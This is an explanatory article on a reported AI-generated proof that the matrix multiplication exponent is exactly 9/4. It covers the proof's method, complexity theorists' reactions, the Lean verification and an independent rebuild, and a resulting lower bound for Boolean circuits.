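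These minimums also rule out some methods that the value of ω alone would allow. For example, a method that used n^(9/4)/log n multiplications would still have the exponent 9/4, but it cannot exist because it would use fewer than n^(9/4)/2 multiplications for large enough n.

### A difficulty taken from another problem

The standard proof that ω is at least 2 cannot be improved to reach 9/4. As Doğan and colleagues present it, that proof flattens the matrix multiplication tensor into an ordinary matrix. In the 2-by-2 case, the 4 × 4 × 4 array becomes a table with 4 rows and 16 columns. The table has rank 4, and its rank cannot exceed the tensor's. The same comparison holds for large tensor powers, which gives 2^ω ≥ 4. A table with four rows cannot have rank above 4, so this method cannot give a higher bound.

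OpenAI's proof connects matrix multiplication to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different, through what computer scientists call a reduction. Reductions are often used to show that one problem is hard if another is, when nobody has proved that the other is hard. The difficulty of element distinctness has been proved, so the conclusion about matrix multiplication is unconditional.

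The lists contain 2^w words of 2w bits each. For w = 10, that is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits in all. One way to find duplicates is to sort the words, which puts equal ones next to each other, and then compare neighbours. A sorting network sorts words using a pattern of comparisons fixed in advance. Kenneth Batcher's 1968 design sorts 2^w words in w(w + 1)/2 rounds, or 55 rounds for 1,024 words. Each word takes part in at most one comparison per round, so the work per input bit grows roughly like w².

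The proof treats tests of this kind as tensor networks. Each node is a small table attached to at most three wires, and each wire carries one bit. For a given list, each way of assigning 0s and 1s to the internal wires picks out one entry from every table. The output is the sum, over all such assignments, of the product of these entries.

An ordinary logic gate fits this description. The table for "and" has wires a, b and c, and holds a 1 where c is the correct answer for a and b and a 0 everywhere else. If every node is a gate or a copier of bits, a single wrong bit makes the product zero, so only the correct calculation contributes to the sum. But the tables may hold any numbers from the field, and the contributions of different assignments may cancel. Tensor networks can therefore do things that logic circuits of the same size might not, and a lower bound for them is harder to prove.

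The preprint contains such a lower bound. For some fixed number η (eta) greater than zero, every network that tests these lists needs more than w^η nodes per input bit once w is large enough. According to Maier, the bound holds even when a network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. This matters because doing several tasks together can take less computation than doing them one by one. If the bound didn't cover shared work, a fast enough method for whole batches might not have led to a contradiction.

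### Repeated compression

Suppose an algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin. OpenAI's proof shows how to use it to compress a network that tests for duplicates into a smaller one that does the same job. One can start with a sorting network and compress it repeatedly. Eventually the network's size per input bit would fall below w^η, which is impossible, so no such algorithm can exist.

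The proof rules out any exponent below 9/4 using only a weak lower limit on the networks. The number of input bits is N = 2^w × 2w, so w is close to log N, and the limit is only N multiplied by a small power of log N. The conclusion about matrices is far stronger, a quarter power of n above the trivial n². But an exponent below 9/4 by any fixed margin, however small, would give a saving that one could apply repeatedly, until the size of the networks fell below any limit of this form.

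Nobody knows the value of η, but the result about ω requires only that η is not zero. Go Check Yourself points out that the computer-checked proof establishes only that a suitable η exists. The proof obtains η as one fifteenth of another positive constant, whose value it doesn't give either. Someone who wanted to know how many nodes a test needs for lists of a particular length would have to find a value for η.

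The compression cannot work for every fast algorithm. Pass and others had already constructed algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 from above as desired. If the repeated compression could start at an exponent of 2.26, the same argument would rule out an algorithm that Pass had constructed. So the saving must disappear at exactly 9/4, and most of the work in the proof is showing that it remains for every exponent below that.

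### Price, triangle and tripod

The proof finds the break-even point by assigning tensors a "price". Each index that several tensors share has a location, and Maier describes the price as behaving like a distance between these locations.

Matrix multiplication has three shared indices. Let aᵢⱼ and bⱼₖ be the entries of the two matrices, and let cₖᵢ stand for the place in the answer where their product belongs. The matrix multiplication tensor is then the sum of all terms

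aᵢⱼ · bⱼₖ · cₖᵢ.

The two matrices share the index j, the second matrix and the answer share k, and the first matrix and the answer share i. If i, j and k are the corners of a triangle, the two matrices and the answer are its sides.

A list of r separate multiplications has terms of the form xₛ · yₛ · zₛ, where all three factors share a single index s that runs from 1 to r. A recipe like Strassen's rewrites the triangle in this form. Each of the r products multiplies a combination of the a's by a combination of the b's and adds the result to certain places in the answer. The speed of matrix multiplication therefore depends on how large r must be for one shared index to replace the three in the triangle. The theorem shows that r must be at least n^(9/4) when i, j and k each take n values.

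The exponent comes from geometry. The critical arrangement of the locations is a tripod, with three arms of equal length that meet in the middle, and Maier reports that it "yields exactly the ratio 9/4". The equal arms suit square matrices, for which i, j and k have the same range. The ranges differ for rectangular matrices, and corollaries in the preprint give exact exponents for some of those shapes too.

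Turning this picture into a compression takes up most of the 111 pages. The construction uses "sphere tensors" and carries out sorting and table lookup inside tensor networks. Maier finds the proof clearly structured but warns that it is long and new. No specialist had publicly assessed the argument when Maier's article appeared on 30 November.

The November proof is very different from the October argument, which derived 9/4 from polynomial multiplication. It has to cover every possible algorithm, including those that have nothing to do with polynomials, and it reaches the same number using lists, networks and distances.

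### What rests on companion papers

The written proof's lower limit on the computation needed to test for duplicates depends on two other manuscripts that OpenAI released the same day. Go Check Yourself locates this dependence in Theorem 2.2 of the preprint. An error in either manuscript could therefore undermine the written argument where the contradiction arises, even if the compression were flawless.

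The Lean version proves the limit on the networks itself, so it does not depend on the companion papers for it. Unlike the preprint, it does not cover circuits with division or the minimum of n^(9/4)/2 for each individual size. The short argument from Strassen's kind of recipe to general circuits fills most of that gap, because it starts from the value of ω, which the Lean version proves.

### Why the cost in bits is still open

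All of this concerns arithmetic circuits, where an operation on two numbers counts as one step however long the numbers are. A Boolean circuit works on single bits, so longer numbers take more steps, but it can also manipulate digits in ways that arithmetic circuits cannot.

Suppose the first row of one matrix is (2, 3) and the first column of another is (4, 5). The first entry of the matrices' product is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which normally takes two multiplications. One can instead pack the row into the number 302 and the column, in the opposite order, into 405. Their product is 122,310, and its middle pair of digits is 23. With long enough numbers, a single multiplication produces an entire matrix product this way.

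The example does not contradict the theorem, because picking out the middle digits is not an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It also does not give a fast Boolean circuit, because packing two n-by-n matrices this way takes a number with at least about n³ digits, and the circuit would have to process them all. But it shows that the theorem does not cover some correct ways to multiply matrices of whole numbers, and someone may find a faster one.

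There are no numbers to pack in the field with only the elements 0 and 1. Addition there is the operation "exclusive or" and multiplication is "and", so an arithmetic circuit over this field is already a Boolean circuit. The theorem still does not apply to every Boolean circuit, because arithmetic and Boolean circuits differ in what counts as a correct answer.

An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial. The Lean version makes this explicit, as Maier notes, by requiring each output to equal the matrix product as an exact polynomial identity. A Boolean circuit only has to give the right value for every choice of bits. The polynomials x²y and xy are different, but they agree whenever x and y are 0 or 1, because then x² = x. A Boolean circuit may therefore output x²y where the answer is xy.

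This small freedom breaks the argument that turned a general circuit into a recipe of Strassen's kind. That argument keeps only the terms with one entry from each matrix, so it would discard x²y, even though x²y equals the correct answer, xy, when x and y are bits. Without such a recipe, there is no decomposition of the matrix multiplication tensor to use in the compression, and the proof can't derive its contradiction.

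The upper bound does carry over to Boolean circuits, because each operation in the two-element field takes one gate. The October result therefore gives circuits that multiply n-by-n matrices of bits with close to n^2.25 gates. Such a circuit has to produce n² output bits, so the best possible exponent is between 2 and 9/4, and the old guess of 2 could still be right in this setting.

Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (29 November 2026) that a 98-year-old mother who believes ω = 2 "might still be right" about Boolean circuits. According to the post, the prevailing expectation is that Boolean circuits also need on the order of n^2.25 gates and that a proof is a long way off, though Gasarch advised waiting 35 days.

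There is some reason to expect the same exponent for algorithms that work directly with bits, since every method behind the records of the past half-century was arithmetic and nobody has lowered the exponent that way. But similar evidence once supported ω = 2. The November preprint implies a new lower bound for Boolean circuits that test lists for duplicates, though that bound exceeds the input size by only a power of a logarithm. A matching bound for matrix multiplication would have to exceed the input size by a factor of n^(1/4).

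## What did complexity theorists say about the November proof?

The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Bill Gasarch each blogged about the November proof within a week. Both accepted that ω is 9/4. They were less surprised by the number than by the fact that a lower bound above 2 could be proved at all. Neither post describes any step of the 111-page argument.

### Aaronson's two shocks

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post of 25 November, Aaronson (2026) describes two separate shocks. He heard about the matrix multiplication proof on the evening of 24 November, over dinner with friends and colleagues. They were still trying to absorb the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released the day before.

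One reaction was to the value of ω itself, which was finally known and turned out to be rational. The definition of ω does not require this. Strassen's 1969 exponent, log₂7, is irrational, and the records of recent decades came from numerical optimisation.

The bigger shock was that an AI had proved a lower bound above 2 for the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. Aaronson had never expected this to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Proving that the classes differ requires showing that some problem in NP needs more steps than any fixed power allows, while proving that ω is above 2 would only require showing that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^0.01 times as many steps as the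 n² entries in the product.

In theory, the matrix problem therefore requires a much smaller step. Aaronson's comparison makes sense because researchers had been unable to take even that step, and no known method seemed likely to work.

During dessert the guests saw another OpenAI paper, on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, in use since the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for N numbers. OpenAI's October release had very slightly lowered the power of the logarithm. The new paper lowers that power to 1/2, up to arbitrarily small margins, and proves that no circuit of linear gates (which only add numbers and multiply them by constants) can do better. For a million numbers, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Here too, the matching lower bound shocked Aaronson more than the faster method did.

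The rest of Aaronson's post is about the pace of events. Aaronson compares the moment to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope, and expects some of the coming algorithms to break cryptosystems now in use. Aaronson writes that the week felt like the beginning of an AI singularity, and hopes it stays confined to the part of the world that deals with hard mathematical problems. A preprint by Yupan Liu, written with the help of AI, had just shown that quantum proof systems with two messages are as powerful as those with any polynomial number of messages. That would have been one of the top results in complexity theory in 2025, but Aaronson now had to make an effort to remember it.

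### The old confidence in ω = 2

Aaronson also claims some vindication. Colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2, and Aaronson had objected whenever the subject came up, seeing no strong argument either for 2 or for a larger value.

The claim is fair, because the evidence for 2 was thin and the colleagues' confidence was misplaced. But Aaronson's view gave no particular reason to predict a larger value, and he does not claim to have predicted one.

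Others had publicly left open the possibility that ω is greater than 2. *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018), a blog post about one of the barrier theorems, ends with the question of whether such theorems help explain why the true limit might be greater than 2. The theorem shows only that a family of methods cannot prove a bound below about 2.00003, and the post adds that the true ω could still be much higher. It also includes a joke calculation in which a quadratic curve through the records since 1968 reaches its lowest point, 2.3357, in 2004.

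Three weeks before the November proof, specialists were still looking for ways to get below 9/4. In *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, dated 2 November, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam call the October bound "remarkable" and sketch a route that might improve on it.

Their idea uses an old theorem of Strassen's about spectral points, the functions that assign a number to every tensor. The values that they assign to 2-by-2 matrix multiplication fill the whole interval from 4 to 2^ω, without gaps. If we write such a value as 2^σ, then σ takes every value from 2 to ω. Suppose someone could convert 43 separate 2-by-2 multiplications into five 4-by-4 multiplications and 92 multiplications of single numbers. (The figures are invented for illustration.) Every spectral point would then have to respect the conversion, which means that

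43 · 2^σ ≤ 5 · 4^σ + 92

for every σ from 2 to ω. At σ = 2 the two sides are equal, at 172. Just above 2 the inequality fails, and from about 2.202 onwards it holds again.

The usual argument tests such an inequality only at σ = ω. It would conclude that ω is either exactly 2 or at least 2.202, which is not an upper bound. Because the values have no gaps, however, the inequality must hold everywhere from 2 to ω, so ω = 2. Every upper bound so far had come from conversions whose inequality never holds again once it fails, so this kind of conversion was unexplored. Vrana and Zuiddam drew a hypothetical conversion of this kind that would have given an exponent below 9/4.

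The November theorem rules out this approach. Since ω is 9/4, any valid conversion must satisfy its inequality everywhere between 2 and 9/4, so the conversion in the example cannot exist.

The theorem also refutes a broader conjecture that Aaronson and Gasarch do not mention. The asymptotic rank conjecture, as Vrana and Zuiddam state it, concerns how fast tensor rank grows as one takes larger powers of a three-dimensional tensor over the complex numbers. It predicts that this growth rate depends only on the ranks of the matrices one gets by flattening the tensor. For 2-by-2 matrix multiplication these ranks are all 4, so the conjecture predicts a growth rate of 4 per power. The true rate is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76.

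Vrana and Zuiddam also point out that if the spectral points constructed so far were the only ones, ω would be 2. So there must be others that nobody has yet constructed. For people who work on tensors, the existence of these other points may matter more in the long run than the value of ω itself, because the same theory applies to many problems besides matrix multiplication.

### Is a proof of P ≠ NP near?

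Aaronson writes that "for the first time ever" he feels in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. A day earlier, Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Gasarch, had described P versus NP as "far out of reach for man or machine", at least for now.

Fortnow was writing about VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. The determinant, which is easy to compute, is a sum of products of the entries, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. The permanent is the same sum with all plus signs. Anthropic proved that arithmetic circuits for the permanent must have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. Ignoring c, this is n^((log n)^(1/3)), which is n² for matrices with 256 rows and n³ for matrices with 134 million. The exponent grows slowly but without limit, so no fixed power of n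 is enough.

Fortnow is cautious because arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, which would make lower bounds for them easier to prove. Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether any input makes a two-layer circuit of "and" and "or" gates output "true". This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. The matching question for an arithmetic circuit is whether the polynomial it computes is zero everywhere, and testing random inputs answers that quickly. If a polynomial of degree 10 is not zero everywhere and we choose each variable at random from 1,000 values, the result is zero at most one time in a hundred, so a few trials will show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere.

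The same caution applies to the matrix result, which is also a theorem about arithmetic circuits. Even the matching statement for Boolean circuits remains open. Proving P ≠ NP would require much stronger bounds for ordinary computation.

Aaronson has a better case if the new methods turn out to be reusable. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), posted a few hours before the dinner, Aaronson wrote that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to work by compressing a computation and then applying diagonalisation, a classical way of constructing a problem that no fast method can solve. Aaronson expects diagonalisation to get these arguments past a barrier called natural proofs, which rules out many other approaches to P ≠ NP. OpenAI's matrix proof also compresses a computation repeatedly. Two long-standing problems were therefore solved within two days by arguments that have something in common,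 and one could reasonably expect more to follow. Fortnow doubts that the methods will reach beyond arithmetic circuits.

Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP changed much less than his sense that a proof is near. It had dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how hard certain problems in NP are. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP brought it back up to 96. He gives no such figure for when a proof might arrive, and presents his sense of 25 November only as a feeling.

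In the same post, Fortnow also calls VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He published the post just after midday on 24 November, hours before Aaronson's guests saw the matrix result, and it does not discuss the matrix exponent, so it is no evidence that he considered the matrix theorem less important. One could defend ranking either result first. VP ≠ VNP gives a bound above every fixed power for a problem that almost everyone believed to be hard. The matrix theorem gives a modest power, but that power is exact, and the theorem contradicts what many people expected.

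### What Gasarch had not considered

In October, Gasarch expected either another improvement or a period without one long enough to suggest that 9/4 was optimal. The 29 November post on Computational Complexity puts that period at "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI", and OpenAI's proof came after 30 days. It had never occurred to Gasarch that 9/4 would be "*proven optimal*", even by the year 2525.

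Gasarch compares this to the old geometry problem of dividing any given angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. David Richeson writes in *Tales of Impossibility*, which Gasarch had reviewed, that people long "knew" this was impossible but had no proof and no notion of what a proof of impossibility would look like. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel published a proof that came from algebra. A ruler and compass can only produce lengths found by solving successive quadratic equations, while trisecting a 60-degree angle requires solving a cubic equation that cannot be reduced to quadratics.

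The comparison is good in that both proofs rule out every possible construction by translating the question into different terms. Wantzel turned geometry into equations, and OpenAI turned matrix multiplication into a test for duplicates in a list. But complexity theorists, unlike the early geometers, already knew what a lower bound was. Markus Bläser, J. M. Landsberg and others had proved several for this problem, but the field lacked a method strong enough to raise the exponent. Another difference is that the geometers had guessed correctly, whereas many complexity theorists had expected ω to be 2. Gasarch does say that the parallel with ω is "not as extreme".

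Gasarch jokingly advised waiting 35 days, until 3 January 2027, for a proof about Boolean circuits. Behind the joke was a failed forecast, which Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. In January 2026, Gasarch still thought that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate hard problems, was 10 to 20 years away, but it took about seven months. The post of 29 November gives no mathematical argument that the bound holds for Boolean circuits, or that a proof is far off.

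### Who had read the proof?

In a post on 24 November, written before hearing of the matrix result, Aaronson admitted to a limited understanding of other new proofs, introducing remarks about VP ≠ VNP with the phrase "from what little I understand so far". In the post of 25 November, Aaronson explained the matrix result but not the method, and did not say how much of the proof he had read. That post appeared early in the afternoon, less than a day after the dinner, so he is unlikely to have read all 111 pages carefully.

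Gasarch's post states the theorem more exactly, including the minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but also leaves out how the proof works. The post shows that Gasarch knew what OpenAI had proved, but it doesn't show whether Gasarch had followed the argument.

Maier's newsletter article of 30 November does describe the argument, but it leaves judgement of the central part, the compression, to experts in algebraic complexity. Early expert opinion is therefore good evidence of how important and unexpected the theorem was, but it adds almost nothing to the case that the proof is correct, which rests on the Lean version.

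### Trusting a proof before reading it

Aaronson now accepts a proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic as correct without reading it, unless there is reason to doubt it, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with proofs in Lean. In the post of 24 November, Aaronson adds that Lean certifies a proof to a much higher standard than journals normally require.

Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post of 21 October, discusses complaints that OpenAI's papers were badly written. In it, Fortnow describes assuming that the proof of every new result is wrong until convinced otherwise. Yet Fortnow admits to having given up on fully understanding several famous proofs written by people. One is the original proof of the PCP theorem, which shows that one can rewrite mathematical proofs so that reading a few random places is enough to catch an error. In such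 cases, Fortnow writes, one sometimes has to trust the authors and other people who "hopefully have read the paper".

Complexity theorists were relying on proofs they had not read long before AI wrote any. But in November there was no author who could explain the thinking behind the proof in a talk, and hardly anyone else had read it yet, so theorists relied on a computer check in Lean instead. For the correctness of individual steps, this is a better guarantee than trusting that a colleague has read the paper, because Lean checks every step, including the tedious ones a reader might skip.

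But Aaronson's assumption is too broad to apply to everything the two companies publish. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean version. Fortnow counted 712 papers in the October release, so the known failures are under half a per cent, but that rate can only rise as more people read the rest. The episode supports trusting results that a computer has checked, including ω = 9/4, much more than it supports trusting a result because OpenAI published it.

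Aaronson also has no patience with critics who seize on "a minor discrepancy between the Lean and informal proofs" to deny that AI has solved these problems. He quotes a friend's remark that after years of crackpot solutions to famous problems, there are now crackpot refutations of real solutions. Aaronson is right that a small mismatch between two versions of an argument does not undo a checked theorem. A mismatch in the theorem's statement would be more serious. As Gasarch pointed out in the October post on Lean, a bug in the software is less of a danger than someone encoding a slightly different theorem from the one intended. People still have to read the definitions, even if Lean checks the steps.

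Within days of the release, Chen Xiangle of Tsinghua University used the result without vouching for it, and said so, in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026). Chen studies how hard it is to decide whether AB = C for three given n-by-n matrices.

A well-known randomized test by Rūsiņš Freivalds quickly checks whether C is the product of A and B. Each trial picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, computes B times r and then A times the result, and compares this with C times r, which takes on the order of n² steps. A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes with a probability of at most one half, so after 20 independent trials the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

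Chen proves that a test that never makes a mistake cannot be that fast. Any such test with s steps yields an algorithm that approximates matrix multiplication as closely as desired, using at most 30s multiplications. Checking a product with certainty therefore has the same exponent as computing it. This theorem holds whatever ω is. Chen uses the value 9/4 only in a corollary, which states that a test that is always right needs at least a constant times n^(9/4) steps. The corollary opens with the word "Assuming" and cites OpenAI's preprint.

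Chen's theorem would have held even if the corollary's assumption had turned out to be false, though Chen would have lost one number. With the assumption, the corollary shows that chance makes the task easier by a factor that grows like n^(1/4), which nobody could have concluded if ω were 2. The constants are unfavourable, since one trial of Freivalds's test takes at most about 6n² steps, and n^(9/4)/30 exceeds that only for matrices with more than a billion rows. Chen's own proof resembles the one it cites in that, by the paper's account, generative AI developed its core, and Chen invites others to verify it.

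### Correct, but not yet explained

Aaronson concedes that it "might take us years to *understand* the solutions". Fortnow illustrates the difference between checking and understanding a proof with a story from 1985. As a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours on Johan Håstad's handwritten proof of a lower bound for simple Boolean circuits, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow presented the proof, the supervisor, Michael Sipser, interrupted and asked for the intuition instead of the details. Fortnow had no intuition for the result until years later, when Fortnow and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

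A Lean check leaves everyone roughly where Fortnow was in Sipser's office, but without having read the proof. After OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, including those with Lean certificates. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture. She found OpenAI's proof of it so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", with claims about a single component scattered throughout the paper. Astra, an OpenAI model, gathered those claims on request.

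By the end of November, the complaint that OpenAI's proofs provide no insight had spread beyond mathematics. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, responds to it by drawing on research into how programmers understand code. Stan Letovsky, who is not a mathematician, wrote a doctoral thesis on that subject in the 1980s, based partly on recordings of programmers thinking aloud while they worked on software. The comparison suits Lean proofs because they are a kind of program, and software too can work without anyone being able to explain it.

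The October bound on ω is an encouraging precedent, because people understood it quickly enough to write several simpler proofs within five weeks. But its main new idea was short, and much of the rest used a theory that specialists already knew. The lower bound will probably take longer to understand, because it connects matrix multiplication to sorting networks and list tests through a long chain of new constructions. Anyone explaining it well would also have to say why 9/4 appears both in the multiplication of polynomials and in the geometry of three equal arms. Gasarch predicted in October that people would eventually read the AI-written proofs, repair them where necessary and explain them, and added after each prediction that it would take time.

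Some theorists had begun to ask what role they should play. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog on 4 December, Mark Braverman of Princeton University describes the mood among researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science as "a mix of fascination and unease" (Braverman, 2026). He objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because that makes mathematicians spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to happen. In his introduction to the post, Aaronson also shared a survey from Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani, which asks theorists how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that machines prove theorems better than people do.

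## What have outsiders checked, and what did they find in the proof?

By 5 December 2026 an outside group, Go Check Yourself, had rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof that ω is 9/4 and found no gaps. The Lean proof covers only circuits without division, but that is enough to settle the exponent. Two theorists who read the written proof noticed that it also implies a kind of lower bound for Boolean circuits that researchers had been seeking since the early 1970s.

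### What the Lean proof certifies

OpenAI put the statement of the theorem in a separate short file. According to Maier, who read it, circuits in the file can use constants, the matrix entries, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and each operation counts as one unit. Its definition of ω is the usual one, except that it leaves out division, and the theorem is that ω equals 9/4 over every field.

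Omitting an operation that the written theorem allows needs a justification, because it leaves fewer circuits to rule out, which makes a lower bound easier to prove.

Over an infinite field, Strassen's 1973 method for removing divisions leaves the exponent unchanged. Given a circuit with divisions that multiplies A by B, the method runs it on A₀ + A and B₀ + B instead, where A₀ and B₀ are fixed matrices. Every intermediate result f then splits into a constant f₀, a part f₁ of degree 1 in the entries of A and B, a part f₂ of degree 2, and parts of higher degree. The circuit's output is (A₀ + A)(B₀ + B), whose degree-2 part is AB, so it is enough to keep track of f₀, f₁ and f₂ at each step.

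If the circuit divides f by g to get h, then f = gh, and comparing the parts gives h₀ = f₀/g₀ and

h₁ = (f₁ − h₀g₁)/g₀

h₂ = (f₂ − h₀g₂ − h₁g₁)/g₀.

Here g₀ is a fixed number, so dividing by it means multiplying by the constant 1/g₀. The division becomes eight operations that the Lean file allows. A multiplication also takes eight, and an addition takes two. A circuit with s operations therefore becomes a division-free circuit with at most 8s operations, and a factor of eight does not change the exponent.

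The method works only if g₀ is never zero. In an infinite field, some choice of A₀ and B₀ always ensures this. In the two-element field, sometimes no choice does, because a polynomial such as x² + x is zero for both possible values of x, and one again has to pass to a larger, infinite field.

### Is it the right theorem?

A wrong statement in Lean can look right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This statement is well-formed in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

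Lean code that proves something weaker than the paper claims is a worse problem than code that states something false, since nobody can prove a false statement. Of the 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems.

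OpenAI prepared the statement of the matrix theorem for a tool called Comparator. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator takes two modules, a "challenge" that states the theorem and a "solution" that proves it. It checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator would reject a solution that relied on a different definition of the exponent somewhere in its hundreds of files, so people have to read only the challenge.

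In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao announces a registry of Lean-verified results and lists what to check before trusting a Lean repository. The proofs must pass Lean's checks and not "cheat" by adding axioms, and the formal statements must mean what the informal description says. Comparator can check the first two conditions but not the third.

How hard that last step is depends on the theorem. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The matrix multiplication theorem is much easier to state, because it only requires defining a circuit and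 how to count its steps. The missing division is the only thing in Maier's account of the challenge file that makes the theorem easier than it should be.

### The rebuild of 5 December

Maier read the challenge file but did not run the proof, and as of 30 November knew of no independent Comparator run. Five days later, Go Check Yourself published its rebuild.

The group built the 592 Lean files that the final theorem depends on, 257,771 lines in total, against a fixed version of Mathlib. It ran none of OpenAI's build scripts, so they could not interfere with the result. All 9,517 build jobs finished without error.

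The group then ran two proof checkers on the result. Leanchecker uses Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. Nanoda is a separate kernel, written in a different programming language, and it accepted all 95,910 declarations, which are the definitions, theorems and other named items in the build. The second kernel is a precaution against flaws that could let Lean accept a false proof. Xena notes that Lean has had such a flaw, known as a soundness bug.

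Go Check Yourself also checked whether the proof used "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, or assumed a convenient fact as a new axiom. It found neither. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which say that two statements that imply each other are equal, that one can choose from non-empty collections without giving a rule, and that equivalent objects can be treated as identical.

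These assumptions fit ordinary mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner which shows that standard set theory translates into the kind of logic Lean uses. The reverse translation also works if one adds axioms about very large infinite sets. The formal version of Thomas Hales's own theorem, on the densest packing of spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took some 20 years of human work. The matrix proof has about half as many lines, and OpenAI published it together with the theorem.

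Go Check Yourself does not say on its audit page who runs the group. That matters less because other people can repeat the check, using the exact versions the group lists and the files it has placed in Zenodo, a public research archive. They should not need exceptional equipment, because the matrix proof is about a fiftieth as long as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at that proof, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the build succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

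In its summary, the group reports running leanchecker and nanoda but doesn't mention Comparator, which would check mechanically whether the rebuilt files prove the exact statement that Maier read. A mismatch is unlikely but still possible. OpenAI's repository still listed the review status of the Lean proof as "unchecked".

### A lower bound for Boolean circuits

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that OpenAI's lower bound for tensor networks that test lists for duplicates also applies to Boolean circuits. New Scientist reported their discovery on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) summarised it the next day in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* on the technology site Paktechstan.

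Under the bound, if the list has N bits in total, a Boolean circuit for this problem needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, for some fixed η greater than zero, so the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the input. Faisal writes that researchers had previously proved only linear bounds, which are fixed multiples of N, for problems of this kind.

Linear bounds are easy to prove, because a circuit whose gates each have two inputs needs at least N − 1 gates just to combine N bits. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But his argument does not identify any particular hard function. For problems that computers solve every day, nobody could rule out circuits with, say, 10N gates.

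The new bound is remarkable because it holds for circuits with no restrictions and concerns a problem that is easy to solve by sorting. Faisal calls it the first faster-than-linear bound for a "non-trivial problem", which is true only for unrestricted circuits. Researchers had long known much larger bounds for restricted ones, such as the very shallow circuits that Håstad studied in the 1980s.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers tensor networks but not Boolean circuits. Zamir said that extending it to circuits would take little additional mathematics, and that he was confident the bound was correct. Go Check Yourself's audit of 5 December includes such an extension, showing in Lean that one can turn any Boolean circuit with N inputs and s gates into a tensor network over the two-element field with at most N + 3s + 2 nodes. The 3s comes from one node for each gate and roughly two more for copying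 its inputs. The copying is needed because a node has at most three wires, so a result that several gates use has to pass through extra nodes.

Since a small circuit would give a small network, the limit on networks becomes a limit on circuits. For lists of 2^w words with 2w bits each, every circuit needs more than

(N · w^η − 3N)/4

gates once w is large enough. Go Check Yourself labels this theorem conditional, because its proof starts from OpenAI's limit on networks. But that limit is among the results the group had just rebuilt and run through both checkers, so the condition holds.

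The group also ruled out a slip in the definitions that would make the problem impossible for any circuit to solve. A theorem about every circuit that solves the problem would then be true but worthless. Go Check Yourself constructed a circuit in Lean that solves it by comparing every pair of words bit by bit, using at most 4N² gates for an input of N bits. For a list of 1,024 words of 20 bits, which has 523,776 pairs, the circuit needs about 21 million gates, well under the limit of 1.7 billion. The group also planted two errors to test its set-up, and the checks caught both.

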